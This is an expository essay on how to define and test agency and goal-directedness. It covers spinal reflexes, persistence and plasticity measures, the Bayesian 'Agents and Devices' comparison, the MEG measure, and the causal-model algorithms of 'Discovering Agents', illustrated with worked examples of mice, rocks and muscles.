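For example, the slot-machine player changes her policy when she loses if we judge each round separately. Over both rounds, she follows one fixed rule: choose at random, then stay after a win and switch after a loss. *Intelligent Agents* adopts the longer view, since the input to Russell and Norvig's agent function is everything the system has perceived so far.

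How much of the past counts as input matters because Kenton and colleagues define agents by changes of policy. If the whole past counts, nothing ever changes its policy, and the definition excludes even people, whom they treat as the prototypical agents. On that view, a person who hears that her actions now have different effects, and acts differently, is applying the same lifelong rule to a new input. A language model with frozen weights is a harder case, since it may answer differently after a user corrects it. Its policy has changed if a round is one reply, but if a round is the whole conversation, the model has followed a fixed policy with the correction as part of its input.

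### Reasons to prefer one description

In practice, nobody can measure a policy whose input is an animal's whole history. Estimating a rule requires observing the system repeatedly under the same inputs, and no animal has the same complete past twice. This is a good reason to restrict the inputs to things that recur, such as a posture or a level of stretch, and to treat the lasting effects of experience as changes to the rule.

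Physiologists draw a similar line when they train people to enlarge or reduce their own H-reflexes. Makihara and colleagues (2014), in *Operant conditioning of the soleus H-reflex does not induce long-term changes in the gastrocnemius H-reflexes*, separate two components of the resulting change. One appears only while the person is doing the training task, and probably reflects a temporary influence from the brain's cortex. The other persists outside the task and appears to reflect a change in the spinal cord itself. It is natural to call the temporary influence an input to the arc and the lasting change a new policy. (Whether a cord cut off from the brain can also learn is a matter for the adaptation test.)

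By this standard, posture is an input. Its effect appears and disappears with the activity, and even within a single stride. *Modulation of soleus stretch reflexes during walking* (2019) includes recordings from an uninjured person whose H-reflex was large in mid-stance and absent in late swing. If each gain were a separate policy, her leg would change policy several times a second. There would also be a great many policies, because the gain can take many values. In *Modulation of soleus muscle H-reflexes and ankle muscle co-contraction with surface compliance* (2020), the gain varied with how people stood, and in young adults it also fell as the surface under them became softer.

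The 2019 paper contains another hint that the arc receives this information from elsewhere. In a person with an incomplete spinal cord injury, the H-reflex remained large late in the swing, when the uninjured person had none. The injury had probably damaged pathways that normally weaken the reflex. Recordings from two people can't establish this, but it fits a fixed local rule with an input from outside the arc. If the system is the whole person, the same signals are internal to it, and her posture is an action rather than an input.

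This doesn't make the other description false. An engineer who wants to copy the leg's behaviour could store a separate gain for each posture and reproduce every movement correctly. But anyone who later claims that the reflex has adapted must use the inputs chosen beforehand, or an ordinary change of posture could be mistaken for learning.

On the thin reading, therefore, a spinal reflex arc has a policy, and the best description of that policy includes posture as well as stretch. Having a policy doesn't by itself make the arc an agent, just as it doesn't make the doorbell or the pocket calculator one.

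## Judging agency from observed behaviour alone

A stretch reflex seems to achieve something that a doorbell doesn't, because the muscle it excites tends to return to its earlier length. Several researchers have tried to turn that kind of impression into tests that use a record of what a system did and in what circumstances, and ignore how it works inside. Such tests would suit reflexes and ants, which can't report any goals they might have.

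### The same end from different starts

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classified behaviour using only a system's outputs and their relation to its inputs. They called active behaviour purposeful if one can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the system has a definite relation to some other object or event. A clock fails this test, even though its designer had a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any particular final position. A target-seeking torpedo passes, and it works by negative feedback, which means that its remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next. Some purposeful behaviour happens without such feedback, as when a snake strikes at a frog too fast to correct the movement by sight.

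Rosenblueth and his co-authors admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. Later philosophers gave observers something more definite to look for. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take two marks of goal-directed systems from this literature:

- **Persistence** is the tendency to return to a path towards the goal after a disturbance. If a passing pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone.
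- **Plasticity** is the tendency to find such a path from different starting points. The torpedo reaches the ship whether someone launches it from the south or the west.

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, describe how a dung beetle that has collected a ball of dung leaves the pile, where other beetles might steal it. The beetle shows plasticity by setting off from any side of the pile, and persistence by holding its course over stones and through grass. It steers by polarised light in the sky, and beetles fitted with headshields that blocked the view overhead could no longer get away from the pile.

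Lee and McShea turned both marks, persistence and plasticity, into measurements. They measure persistence by how much more often than chance a system moves towards the goal. On a line, random movement heads towards the goal half the time, so only the excess over half counts. They measure plasticity by how much longer the path becomes, compared with a straight run, as the starting distance grows. Reaching the goal isn't enough, because even a random walk in one or two dimensions eventually reaches any given goal if nothing blocks it. They applied both measures to bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and to a person following a heat gradient. The results are matters of degree, and Lee and McShea decline to set a threshold above which a system counts as goal-directed.

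The standard difficulty for judging agency from behaviour alone is a ball in a bowl, which rolls to the bottom from any point on the side and does so again after a push. The philosopher Ernest Nagel excluded the ball because it has no internal parts that respond to one another, but nobody can learn that from its path. Babcock and McShea accept that even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed. They don't count it as an agent, because gravity guides it from outside, while an agent's guidance comes largely from within. That may be right, but their distinction, like Nagel's, depends on something other than the trajectory.

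These measures can also miss agents, because nobody can measure how directly an agent is approaching a goal that doesn't exist. Lee and McShea cite Israel Scheffler's objection that people pursue such goals, for example the Holy Grail.

### Flint's optimising systems

*The ground of optimization* (2020), an essay by the AI researcher Alex Flint, generalises the idea beyond movement through space. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a large set of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target ones, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes whatever does the optimising and whatever it acts on. When a team builds a house, the system is the builders, the timber and the site together, and if a storm knocks down a wall, the builders put it up again.

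The definition also covers a ball rolling in a valley. This is not a problem for an account of optimisation, but it means the definition can't be used unaltered as a test of agency. Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, distinguishes agents from the ball by saying that agents are "trying" to bring about the change, but an observer needs a test for whether a system is trying. Researchers also have no accepted formal definition of an optimising system, according to Dovetail's *Defining optimization*.

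Kenton and colleagues raise a different objection, that Flint's definition doesn't indicate which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested looking for a part that one can change to redirect the whole system towards a different target, as when the builders receive a new plan. Kenton and colleagues reply that changing almost any part of a system changes where it is likely to end up. For example, tilting the bowl changes where the ball settles, even though neither the bowl nor the ball is an agent.

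### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two kinds of explanation for the same observed behaviour. A device hypothesis maps each input directly to an output. An agent hypothesis attributes a goal to the system and derives the outputs from what would serve that goal in the system's environment. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to the observed outputs, so one can compare the hypotheses using Bayes' rule.

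Let M_d be the probability that the device hypotheses give to the record, averaged according to how plausible each one was beforehand, and let M_g be the same average for the agent hypotheses. Orseau and colleagues start from even odds between the two groups, which gives:

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Suppose an animal comes to a fork ten times, with food on one side, and turns towards the food every time. A device that flips a fair coin would produce this record with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. An agent that wants food but errs one time in ten would produce it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. If these are the only two hypotheses and both were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the animal is an agent is 0.35 / (0.35 + 0.001), or about 99.7%.

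But a coin-flipper is a feeble rival. A device that always turns towards food, and has no goal, would produce the record with probability 1. The answer now depends on how plausible that device was before anyone watched the animal:

| Share of the device prior given to "always turn towards food" | M_d | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.011 | 97% |
| 10% | 0.101 | 78% |
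| 50% | 0.500 | 41% |

The ten moves are the same in every row. Watching the animal for longer won't necessarily show whether it is an agent or a device. If it never errs, a longer record is evidence against an agent that errs one time in ten, but one can instead propose an agent that never errs. That hypothesis predicts every move exactly as well as the device hypothesis does, so only their priors distinguish them.

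Orseau and colleagues average over many rules instead of picking out single ones like these. In their worked tests, the device average covers every possible set of response probabilities, with a separate set for each situation the system can perceive, while the agent average covers every error rate. For the ten moves, with food as the only goal considered, the agent score is 1/11. The device score depends on how one describes the moves. If the outputs are "towards" and "away", there is one situation and the device score is also 1/11, a tie. If the outputs are "left" and "right", and the food was on each side five times, a device needs a separate response for each side. The device score is then 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36, and the probability of an agent rises to 77%.

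A goal scores well on this test when it covers many situations that a device would have to handle one by one. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. They place the thermostat "on the knife edge" between device and agent, because "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near this temperature" are about equally simple.

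One test of the method used a triangle moving around a grid, with four coloured balloons as its possible goals. The device explanation fitted much better when the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its path was more than 900 times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The agent explanation still fitted better when the triangle took 66 steps over a route that needed 36. When the triangle moved at random, the method gave a 92% probability that it was a device.

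In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned back towards a different one. The device explanation won by a wide margin when agents were assumed to keep a single goal, but the agent explanation won by an even wider margin when agents could occasionally change goals. An observer could therefore reach either conclusion from the same path, depending on whether they considered that an agent might change its goal.

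One way to try to remove this dependence is to consider every rule that a computer could follow and give shorter rules more weight, but this makes agents harder to distinguish from devices. A program that takes a goal and works out the best actions is a rule from inputs to outputs, so the device group contains an imitation of every agent. Describing an agent as a device therefore adds at most the fixed length of that program to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this effect by also penalising rules that take a long time to compute. They don't claim to have removed the observer's influence, and they call the resulting probability subjective.

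### How much a goal helps prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than chance does, rather than comparing agent and device explanations. MEG avoids the sorting of variables that Carey questioned in "Discovering Agents", which Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt also co-wrote. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the earlier algorithm finds an agent in a model of a mouse seeking cheese if the model lists the mouse's rule as a separate mechanism variable, but finds none if it doesn't, although the two models are essentially the same.

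To calculate the score, one first proposes a goal, written as a utility function *U* that gives a value to each outcome. The next step is to predict how a system with that goal would behave. Since real agents are often imperfect, MacDermott and colleagues use a whole family of predictions, one for each level of success. Each predicted policy reaches its level of success and is otherwise as random as possible, so it assumes nothing else about the system. The score is the accuracy of the best prediction in the family minus the accuracy of guessing:

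MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log (1/|dom(D)|) ) ]

π is the system's actual policy, π′ is a predicted policy from the family, *D* is a decision, Pa_D is the information available for it, and |dom(D)| is the number of options. E_π is the average over what the system actually does. For a single decision, each predicted policy gives an option a probability proportional to exp(β × the option's expected utility). When β is zero the choice is random, and a larger β makes the better option more likely to be chosen.

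Suppose a system has two options and chooses the better one 90% of the time. The most accurate prediction in the family also gives that option a probability of 0.9, and guessing gives it 0.5. With logarithms to base 2, the score is:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53 bits

The maximum for one choice between two options is 1 bit, for a system that always chooses the better one. A system that chooses at random scores 0. The paper's own example is a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, and it scores 0.28 bits. (MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make this 0.19 out of 0.69.)

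A mouse that went towards the cheese only 10% of the time would also score 0.53 bits. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that avoiding something so reliably is no more likely to be an accident than reaching it. They mention giving such cases a negative score as an alternative.

A system scores lower when its goal is easy to reach. In one experiment, a simulated agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal beside a cliff. When the goal grew from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because more policies would now do well, so success was weaker evidence of aiming for the goal. *Behavioral Sufficient Statistics for Goal-Directedness* makes a similar correction by averaging a system's success over many cases and subtracting a measure of how easy the goal is to reach.

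MEG requires slightly more than a record of behaviour. Its predictions use the expected results of every option, including those the system never took, and MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can compute the score from observational data alone. An observer can see what lies down the other arm of a maze, but to score an ant that always fights, they would have to know what would have happened if it had run away.

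The choice of outcome matters even more. If the proposed goal can refer to the system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the highest score. A doorbell, for example, would be perfectly directed towards ringing whenever someone presses the button. MacDermott and colleagues therefore advise measuring goals over things outside the system's outputs. But a system with a strong goal can score close to zero if researchers measure the wrong things, so a low score may only mean that nobody has guessed the goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects that the measure gives unintuitive results in some cases and is impossible to compute in others.

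The doorbell's perfect score illustrates a general result. Simon McGregor, a co-author of "Agents and Devices", later worked with Nathaniel Virgo and others on *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), a mathematical account of Dennett's stance. They found that every system with inputs and outputs can be interpreted as having beliefs and desires, though the interpretation may be trivial. The proofs are in the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025). Finding a goal that fits a system's behaviour is therefore not enough to show that the system is an agent. A useful test compares how well that goal and some alternative explain the behaviour. Orseau's team and MacDermott's team chose different alternatives.

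### One choice, and one rock

Kenton and colleagues raised two objections to "Agents and Devices", one of which concerns systems with very few possible behaviours. They read the paper as defining an agent as a system whose behaviour one can describe more briefly by naming its goal, as "it wants to win" does for a Go program. But if a system only ever chooses between left and right, "it goes left" is already as short as a description can be, so naming a goal can't shorten it.

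For a single choice this is correct. Both of Orseau and colleagues' averages give one move towards food a probability of 1/2, so observing it doesn't change the odds. More moves help only if the circumstances vary, as the tie at 1/11 showed. MEG works better here because it compares the goal with guessing rather than with a short description. Even one binary choice can score above zero, but never more than 1 bit. MacDermott and colleagues would call that a limit on the evidence, and I think they would be right, since a small score for a simple system doesn't show that the system lacks a goal.

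The other objection is that a test based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock blocking a pipe for an agent whose goal is to stop the water.

The criteria of persistence and plasticity exclude the rock fairly well. If someone takes it out and puts it on the ground, it stays there. A loose rock upstream in a narrowing pipe is harder to exclude. The current carries it into the gap from many starting points and pushes it back if something dislodges it, so it meets both criteria, as the ball in the bowl does.

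MEG can misjudge a rock that blocks a pipe if the record covers only one pipe. If we treat the rock's size as a choice among small, medium and large, and only medium blocks the flow, then the rock's size is the best option every time. It scores log₂3, or 1.58 bits, which is the maximum. If the record instead covers three equally common widths of pipe, with the same rock in each, the rock fits one time in three, as often as a random guess would, and its score falls to 0.

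The objection also has some force under Orseau and colleagues' formulas. If someone measures the rock on ten days and considers no goal except blocking the pipe, the agent average is 1/11 and the device average is 1/66, which makes the rock 86% likely to be an agent. Anyone who knows that rocks keep their size would add a device hypothesis that the size stays constant. If that hypothesis receives half of the device prior, the probability drops to 15%. But that correction comes from what people already know about rocks, not from the ten measurements.

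Records of behaviour in varied conditions can rule out a rock as an agent, but they can't rule out everything that fits a goal by accident. A plug of foam that swells until it meets the wall would fit all three pipes and earn a perfect score. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure describes behaviour only in the recorded conditions. They suggest that changing those conditions by intervention, as Kenton and colleagues do, might separate true goals from ones that merely happen to fit.

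### What the tests make of a reflex

If an experimenter rotates someone's ankle and stretches the calf muscle, the reflex pulls against the stretch. It does this for both small and larger stretches, so if the goal is the muscle's earlier length, the reflex shows some persistence and plasticity, as does a rubber band. Rosenblueth and colleagues would find negative feedback in a standing person, whose reflexes keep responding as she sways. The knee jerk is closer to the snake's strike, because the hammer's brief stretch is largely over by the time the leg kicks.

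Under Orseau and colleagues' test, the reflex is much like a thermostat. "Contract in proportion to the stretch" and "keep the muscle at this length" are both short descriptions, and both predict a contraction after each tap. Measurements of standing people would not distinguish between them, so the test's answer would depend on the priors.

Capaday and Stein found much weaker reflexes in walking than in standing, which would be hard to explain if the muscle's only goal were to keep its length. The device description can account for the difference with posture as an added input. The agent description can also account for it if the goal is to stand steadily and walk freely, since strong reflexes help with standing and hinder walking. That single goal explains several reflex gains, which counts in favour of the agent description under the test. But the goal is more plausible for a person than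 for an arc in her leg, so the better fit may be evidence about the person rather than the arc.

The reflex scores high on MEG. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calf muscle is stretched on half of occasions, and that 95% of the time the arc makes the response that best restores the muscle's length, contracting it after a stretch and not contracting it otherwise. The arc then scores 0.71 bits, well above the mouse that finds the cheese four times in five. Hardly anyone would conclude that the arc is more of an agent than the mouse. A simple mechanism can be very good at one thing, and MacDermott and colleagues call goal-directedness a key aspect of agency, not the whole of it.

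In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama require more than reliable correction. A system must also start an action in relation to a goal and end it in a meaningful way, by registering success, persisting or giving up. The stretch reflex corrects, but it starts when the spindles fire and fades when their firing subsides, and nothing in the muscle recordings suggests that it registers success. Samir Okasha distinguishes the old debate about the apparent goal-directedness of living things from the debate over whether animals are capable of goal-directed behaviour, as researchers in animal cognition use the term. The reflex can reasonably be called goal-directed in the first sense, but this is not evidence that it is goal-directed in the second.

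In all these recordings, contracting the muscle shortens it, so they can't show whether the reflex would change its rule if contracting made the stretch worse. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the contraction does.

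## Testing whether a policy adapts to its consequences

To find out whether a system would change its policy if its actions had different effects, we have to change the effects and measure the policy again, or know the system well enough to predict the result. "Discovering Agents", by Kenton and colleagues, gives a way to model such experiments, two algorithms for interpreting them, and a theorem about when the algorithms are correct.

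### A causal model with two layers

A causal model is a list of variables with an equation for each one, which gives its value in terms of other variables and some random noise. People usually draw it as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first can change the second. A mechanised causal model contains both the object-level variables and their mechanisms, which makes six variables for the mouse on ice:

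| What happens in one round | The mechanism behind it |
|---|---|
| *D*: the mouse sets off left or right | *D̃*: the mouse's decision rule |
| *X*: the mouse ends up on the left or the right | *X̃*: the chance that it moves as chosen and doesn't slip the other way |
| *U*: the mouse gets the cheese or doesn't | *Ũ*: the chance that the cheese is on the right |

Within a round, arrows run from *D* to *X* and from *X* to *U*. Each mechanism has an arrow to its own variable. There may also be arrows between mechanisms, and these are the ones that reveal agents.

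Most causal modelling assumes that mechanisms don't affect one another. For example, one country may have higher mountains than another, but the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in both. An agent breaks this assumption. Like the slot-machine player, the mouse learns from earlier rounds, so its decision rule changes if the cheese moves. There is therefore an arrow from *Ũ* to *D̃*. Arrows between mechanisms can also form a loop, as when two tennis players keep adjusting to each other's habits.

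An experimenter can intervene on either layer, but testing for agency requires a mechanism intervention, which changes how things work in every round. If she sands the ice, for instance, the mouse can discover over many rounds that it no longer slips, and change its rule accordingly. An object-level intervention sets what happens on one occasion. For example, she might pick the mouse up as it sets off and put it in the left square. The mouse settled on its rule before the round began, so it has no chance to adapt, and its failure to do so is no evidence against agency.

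### The mouse's best choice

In the paper's example, the mouse moves as it chose with probability 0.75, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. A mouse that sets off to the right can get the cheese in two ways. It can arrive on the right and find the cheese there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left and find it there instead (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Its total chance is 0.70, and the same calculation for setting off to the left gives 0.30. Other settings give different results:

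| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success going right | Success going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

If the cheese is instead on the right only one time in ten, the two values swap, and a mouse that knows this will go left. It will also go left if the cheese keeps its original odds but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. The mouse's rule therefore has arrows coming from both the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism.

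Two of the rows show how an experiment can miss these arrows. If an experimenter changes the ice from 0.75 to 0.25 and the cheese from 0.9 to 0.1 at the same time, the mouse's behaviour won't change, because right is still the better choice. It also won't change if she lowers the chance that the cheese is on the right no further than 0.6. She has to change one mechanism at a time, and by enough to make a different rule better.

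### Two cuts

So far, the mouse might be interested in cheese or in where it stands, since it responds to changes in both mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues separate these possibilities by cutting variables off from their effects. They call the cut a structural mechanism intervention. It changes a variable's mechanism so that the variable no longer depends on the things that normally influence it within a round:

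Pr(*V* | Pa_V, do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*)) = Pr(*V* | do(*Ṽ* = *ṽ*))

Pa_V stands for the object-level variables that normally influence *V*, and "do" means that the experimenter sets the mechanism rather than just observing it. The equation means that once she has set *Ṽ* this way, knowing Pa_V no longer helps predict *V*. Because the cut affects every round, the mouse can learn about it.

The experimenter gives the mouse cheese in half of the rounds, wherever it ends up. Going in either direction now leads to cheese half the time, however slippery the ice is, so the mouse has no reason to adapt when the ice changes. It had responded to the ice only because its position affected whether it got the cheese.

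**Making position independent of choice.** The experimenter carries the mouse to the right-hand square in 80% of rounds, whichever way it sets off. The mouse eats in 74% of rounds when the cheese is usually on the right and 26% when it is usually on the left, but its choice of direction has no effect on how often it eats. If the mouse had been changing direction because doing so helped it eat, it will now stop responding to where the cheese is.

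A terminal edge is an arrow between mechanisms that passes a test based on each of these cuts. An arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ* is terminal if:

1. *Ṽ* still responds to *W̃* after someone cuts *W* off from everything that *W* affects; and
2. *Ṽ* stops responding to *W̃* after someone cuts *V* off from everything that *V* affects.

The first condition picks out things that matter to the agent for their own sake, and the second picks out outputs that adapt because of their effects. The arrow from the cheese mechanism to the mouse's rule meets both conditions. Getting cheese affects nothing else in the model, so there is nothing to cut it off from, and the response disappears once the mouse's choice has no effect. The arrow from the ice mechanism fails the first condition. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision and the cheese is its utility, meaning something it values for its own sake. Its position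 is neither. (In DeepMind's announcement, Kenton and colleagues describe terminal edges roughly, using only the first condition. Leaving out the second would let in many systems that aren't agents.)

### The algorithms as a procedure

Algorithm 1 draws the diagram and marks the terminal edges. Algorithm 2 identifies the agents from the marked diagram. Together they have seven steps.

1. List the variables. For each one, and for its mechanism, specify how to measure it and how to set it.
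2. Take any two variables. Hold all the others fixed, change one of the pair, and see whether the probabilities for the other change. If they do under any setting of the remaining variables, draw an arrow. Repeat this for every pair, in both directions.
3. Check that the diagram has the right form. Each object-level variable should have exactly one mechanism, and no object-level variable should affect a mechanism. If a mouse changes its rule in the middle of a round, the diagram fails this check and Algorithm 1 stops with an error.
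4. For each arrow from *W̃* to *Ṽ*, cut *W* off from everything it affects and change *W̃* again. If *Ṽ* still changes, mark the arrow as terminal for now.
5. Cut *V* off from everything it affects, and change *W̃* once more. If *Ṽ* still changes, remove the mark.
6. Call *V* a decision if a terminal edge leads into its mechanism, and call *W* a utility if a terminal edge leads out of its mechanism. Everything else is chance.
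7. Assign decisions and utilities that terminal edges connect, directly or through others, to the same agent.

For the mouse, this gives one agent with one decision and one utility. It gives no agents for a purely physical chain, in which *X* causes *Y* and *Y* causes *Z* by fixed laws, because the chain has no arrows between mechanisms.

The procedure requires many experiments. The mouse's six variables make 30 ordered pairs. If every variable had only two settings, the other four could take 16 combinations for each pair, which makes 480 comparisons before any cutting. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of variables, and Kenton guessed in a comment under zac_kenton's post that the running time does too. But the leave-one-out procedure as written also goes through the combinations, whose number grows much faster. Kenton and colleagues mention more efficient methods, which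 require further assumptions.

### Merging variables

Kenton also suggested reducing the work involved by merging variables. He had no results to support it, but he expected that merging would rarely change whether a model contains any agents, though it could change how many.

A later paper, *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), proves part of it. The paper studies when several parts of a system count as a single agent. It shows that merging parts that each follow a fixed rule can't produce a whole that changes its rule, provided, among other things, that the merged description keeps different inputs distinct. For example, the colony sends out more fighters as a threat grows, though every ant follows a fixed rule. If the description records the level of threat, the colony also follows a fixed rule, with the threat as an input, but if it lumps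 several levels together, the colony may appear to change its rule.

Merging can also turn two agents into one. Kenton and colleagues describe an actor-critic program, a learning program with two parts. The critic learns to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor uses those predictions to choose actions. If someone changes how actions affect the world, the critic revises its predictions and the actor then changes its choices. But step 2 holds everything else fixed, including the critic's rule, so the actor doesn't respond. The algorithms therefore find two agents, an actor whose utility is the predicted reward rather than the actual reward, and a critic whose utility is accuracy.

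If the model leaves out the critic, the critic's learning becomes part of the actor's mechanism, and the program looks like a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues considered this an accurate but less detailed description of the program, and Jørgensen and colleagues proved that it is a valid simplification in their formal sense. So an experimenter who holds the learning part of an animal fixed may conclude that the rest doesn't adapt, even though the whole animal does.

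### What Theorem 1 guarantees

Theorem 1 says that if a system meets five assumptions, Algorithm 1 followed by Algorithm 2 gives exactly the right diagram of its agents. They find every decision and every utility, include nothing that is neither, and assign each to the correct agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. **Separate agents.** If one links each decision to the utilities it affects for the same agent, each connected group belongs to one agent and contains at least one decision and one utility.
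2. **Optimal choice.** Every agent makes the best possible choice in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter has changed. This means that it takes account of those changes and of what other agents will do.
3. **No idle switching.** If several rules are equally good, an agent always picks the same one.
4. **No imitators.** Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal edges leading into them.
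5. **Free intervention.** The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way she likes.

The theorem assumes optimal choice, but animals make mistakes, stick to habits and often don't know that anything has changed. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to them, though the test can still work. A mouse that goes right in 80% of rounds, and in 40% after the cheese moves, has adapted, even though its choices are far from optimal both before and after the move.

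Kenton and colleagues give weaker conditions under which the algorithms will still find a decision, though they may also produce false positives. The model must include the agent's goal or an intermediate step towards it, and the goal must matter enough to shape the agent's behaviour. The experimenter must also be able to change which policy works best, in a way the agent can respond to. A laboratory experiment with a hungry mouse can meet these conditions.

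The other assumptions can fail for animals too. Once the experimenter has stopped the mouse's choice from affecting its position, both directions are equally good, and a real mouse may drift from one to the other for no reason. If it happens to drift when the cheese moves, step 5 removes the terminal mark and the mouse no longer counts as an agent. Switching the cheese back and forth many times makes such a coincidence less likely. Experimenters can rarely intervene freely on animals, especially where step 2 requires them to set an animal's own decision rule.

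The assumption that agents are separate fails when they cooperate. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot assistant make separate decisions but share a utility, and Algorithm 2 treats them as a single agent. It would presumably do the same with two birds feeding the same chicks. The algorithms can also miss an agent that influences its own utility only by changing how another agent behaves. Kenton and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

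Jørgensen and colleagues avoid assuming that agents choose optimally. They specify a standard of rationality, which defines the policies an agent with a given utility might adopt in each set of circumstances. The standard could require the best policy or allow any policy that comes close. A system is an agent, relative to that standard and utility, if its policy meets the standard in all circumstances.

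This makes agency relative to two choices, and some of those choices are trivial. If the utility is the same whatever happens, every policy is equally good, and even a doorbell is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent "non-trivial" only if its policy differs between at least two sets of circumstances. A doorbell's rule is fixed, so it doesn't qualify. But a muscle's rule changes when it tires, because it responds more weakly to the same nerve signal. Taken literally, their definition makes the muscle a non-trivial agent under that same constant utility. Anyone using the definition should therefore specify, before looking at the results, a goal that some outcomes meet better than others.

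### Systems the test wrongly clears

An agent may fail to adapt because it can't detect that anything has changed. An experimenter can tell a person that an action now has different consequences, but a mouse has to find out for itself. When the cheese moves to the left, a mouse that keeps going right succeeds in 30% of rounds instead of 70%. It can't learn much from a single failure, because it failed in 30% of rounds before. Over ten rounds it succeeds about three times instead of seven, which is easier to notice. An experimenter who stopped after one round could easily mistake the mouse for a system with a fixed rule. A mouse that has just eaten may also fail to adapt, because the cheese doesn't matter enough to it.

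This is a reasonable excuse for the mouse, but it would also excuse a rock that blocks a pipe. The rock can't detect that the pipe has become wider either, and nobody concludes that it is an ill-informed agent. The mouse is different because there is some way to inform it. A negative result counts against agency only to the extent that the experimenter has tried the ways in which information could reach the system and affect its behaviour. A reflex that never receives any sign of what its contraction has done is like the rock in this respect, but a reflex that receives such signals needs a test long enough for them to have an effect.

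Algorithm 1 takes exact probabilities as input, but an experimenter has only counts. A mouse that goes right with a fixed probability of 0.7 will usually do so between about 61 and 79 times in 100 rounds. A small difference between two sets of rounds may therefore be due to chance, and a small change in the rule may go undetected.

### Systems the test wrongly flags

Suppose a muscle pulls a lever, and an experimenter changes the consequences of pulling by adding a motor that resists the pull. After several hundred rounds, the muscle tires and produces less force for the same nerve signal. So the rule connecting signal to force changed after the consequences did. If the experimenter stopped at step 2, she would draw an arrow from the lever's mechanism to the muscle's, and the muscle would look as adaptive as the mouse.

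The experimenter can usually tell the difference by preventing the muscle's pull from affecting the lever. She attaches the lever to a stronger motor, which moves it along a set path however hard the muscle pulls. She then compares a path that strains the muscle with a gentle one. The muscle still tires more on the strenuous path. Because this response persists when pulling has no effect on the lever, she removes the terminal mark at step 5 and doesn't classify the muscle's pull as a decision.

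The paper gives an example of an ordinary mechanism that responds to another one without being a decision. A recommendation program chooses content to maximise the clicks that a model of the user predicts. If developers trained the model on past clicks, different user reactions would have produced a different model, so there is an arrow into the mechanism behind the predicted clicks. But the predicted clicks affect nothing else within the round, so there are no effects to cut off and the response can't disappear. The algorithms therefore classify the prediction as the program's utility, not as a decision.

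The cut doesn't work when a physical change depends on the system's own effects. Suppose the muscle lifts a weight and tires faster when the weight is heavier. To cut the pull off from the weight, the experimenter has a crane raise the weight to a set height regardless of the pull. The muscle then carries no load, and the crane's movements don't affect how tired it gets. The response disappears, just as the mouse's did, so the algorithms would classify the muscle's pull as a decision and the height of the weight as its utility.

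Theorem 1 doesn't cover this case, because it assumes there are no imitators. Kenton and colleagues use that assumption to prove that the algorithms never label a non-decision as a decision. The guarantee is therefore limited to systems in which only decisions respond in this way, and someone testing a disputed case can't assume that the system is one of these.

Checking the direction of the change helps. A tired muscle doesn't lift the weight as high, which is the opposite of what an agent with that goal would want. Algorithm 1 tests only for a difference, but the definition by Jørgensen and colleagues requires a policy that suits the stated goal, which excludes the tired muscle. Training is harder to exclude. A muscle that regularly lifts heavy weights grows stronger, which helps it to lift them, and it stops growing stronger if a crane does the lifting instead. This adaptation meets both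 of Kenton and colleagues' conditions for a terminal edge, and the change is in the right direction. One can accept that the muscle is a very simple agent, or conclude that adapting to consequences isn't sufficient for agency.

It would be easier to accept the muscle as an agent if agency came in degrees. But as MacDermott and colleagues point out, the method in "Discovering Agents" makes only a binary distinction, so it classifies a muscle that strengthens over several weeks the same way as a person who changes her plans on hearing one sentence.

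### Clarification or identification?

Kenton and colleagues claim in the conclusion of the 2022 paper that their algorithms describe an experimental process that someone could carry out "in principle and under some assumptions". They added a similar qualification to the abstract in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), where they say that the algorithm discovers agents "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

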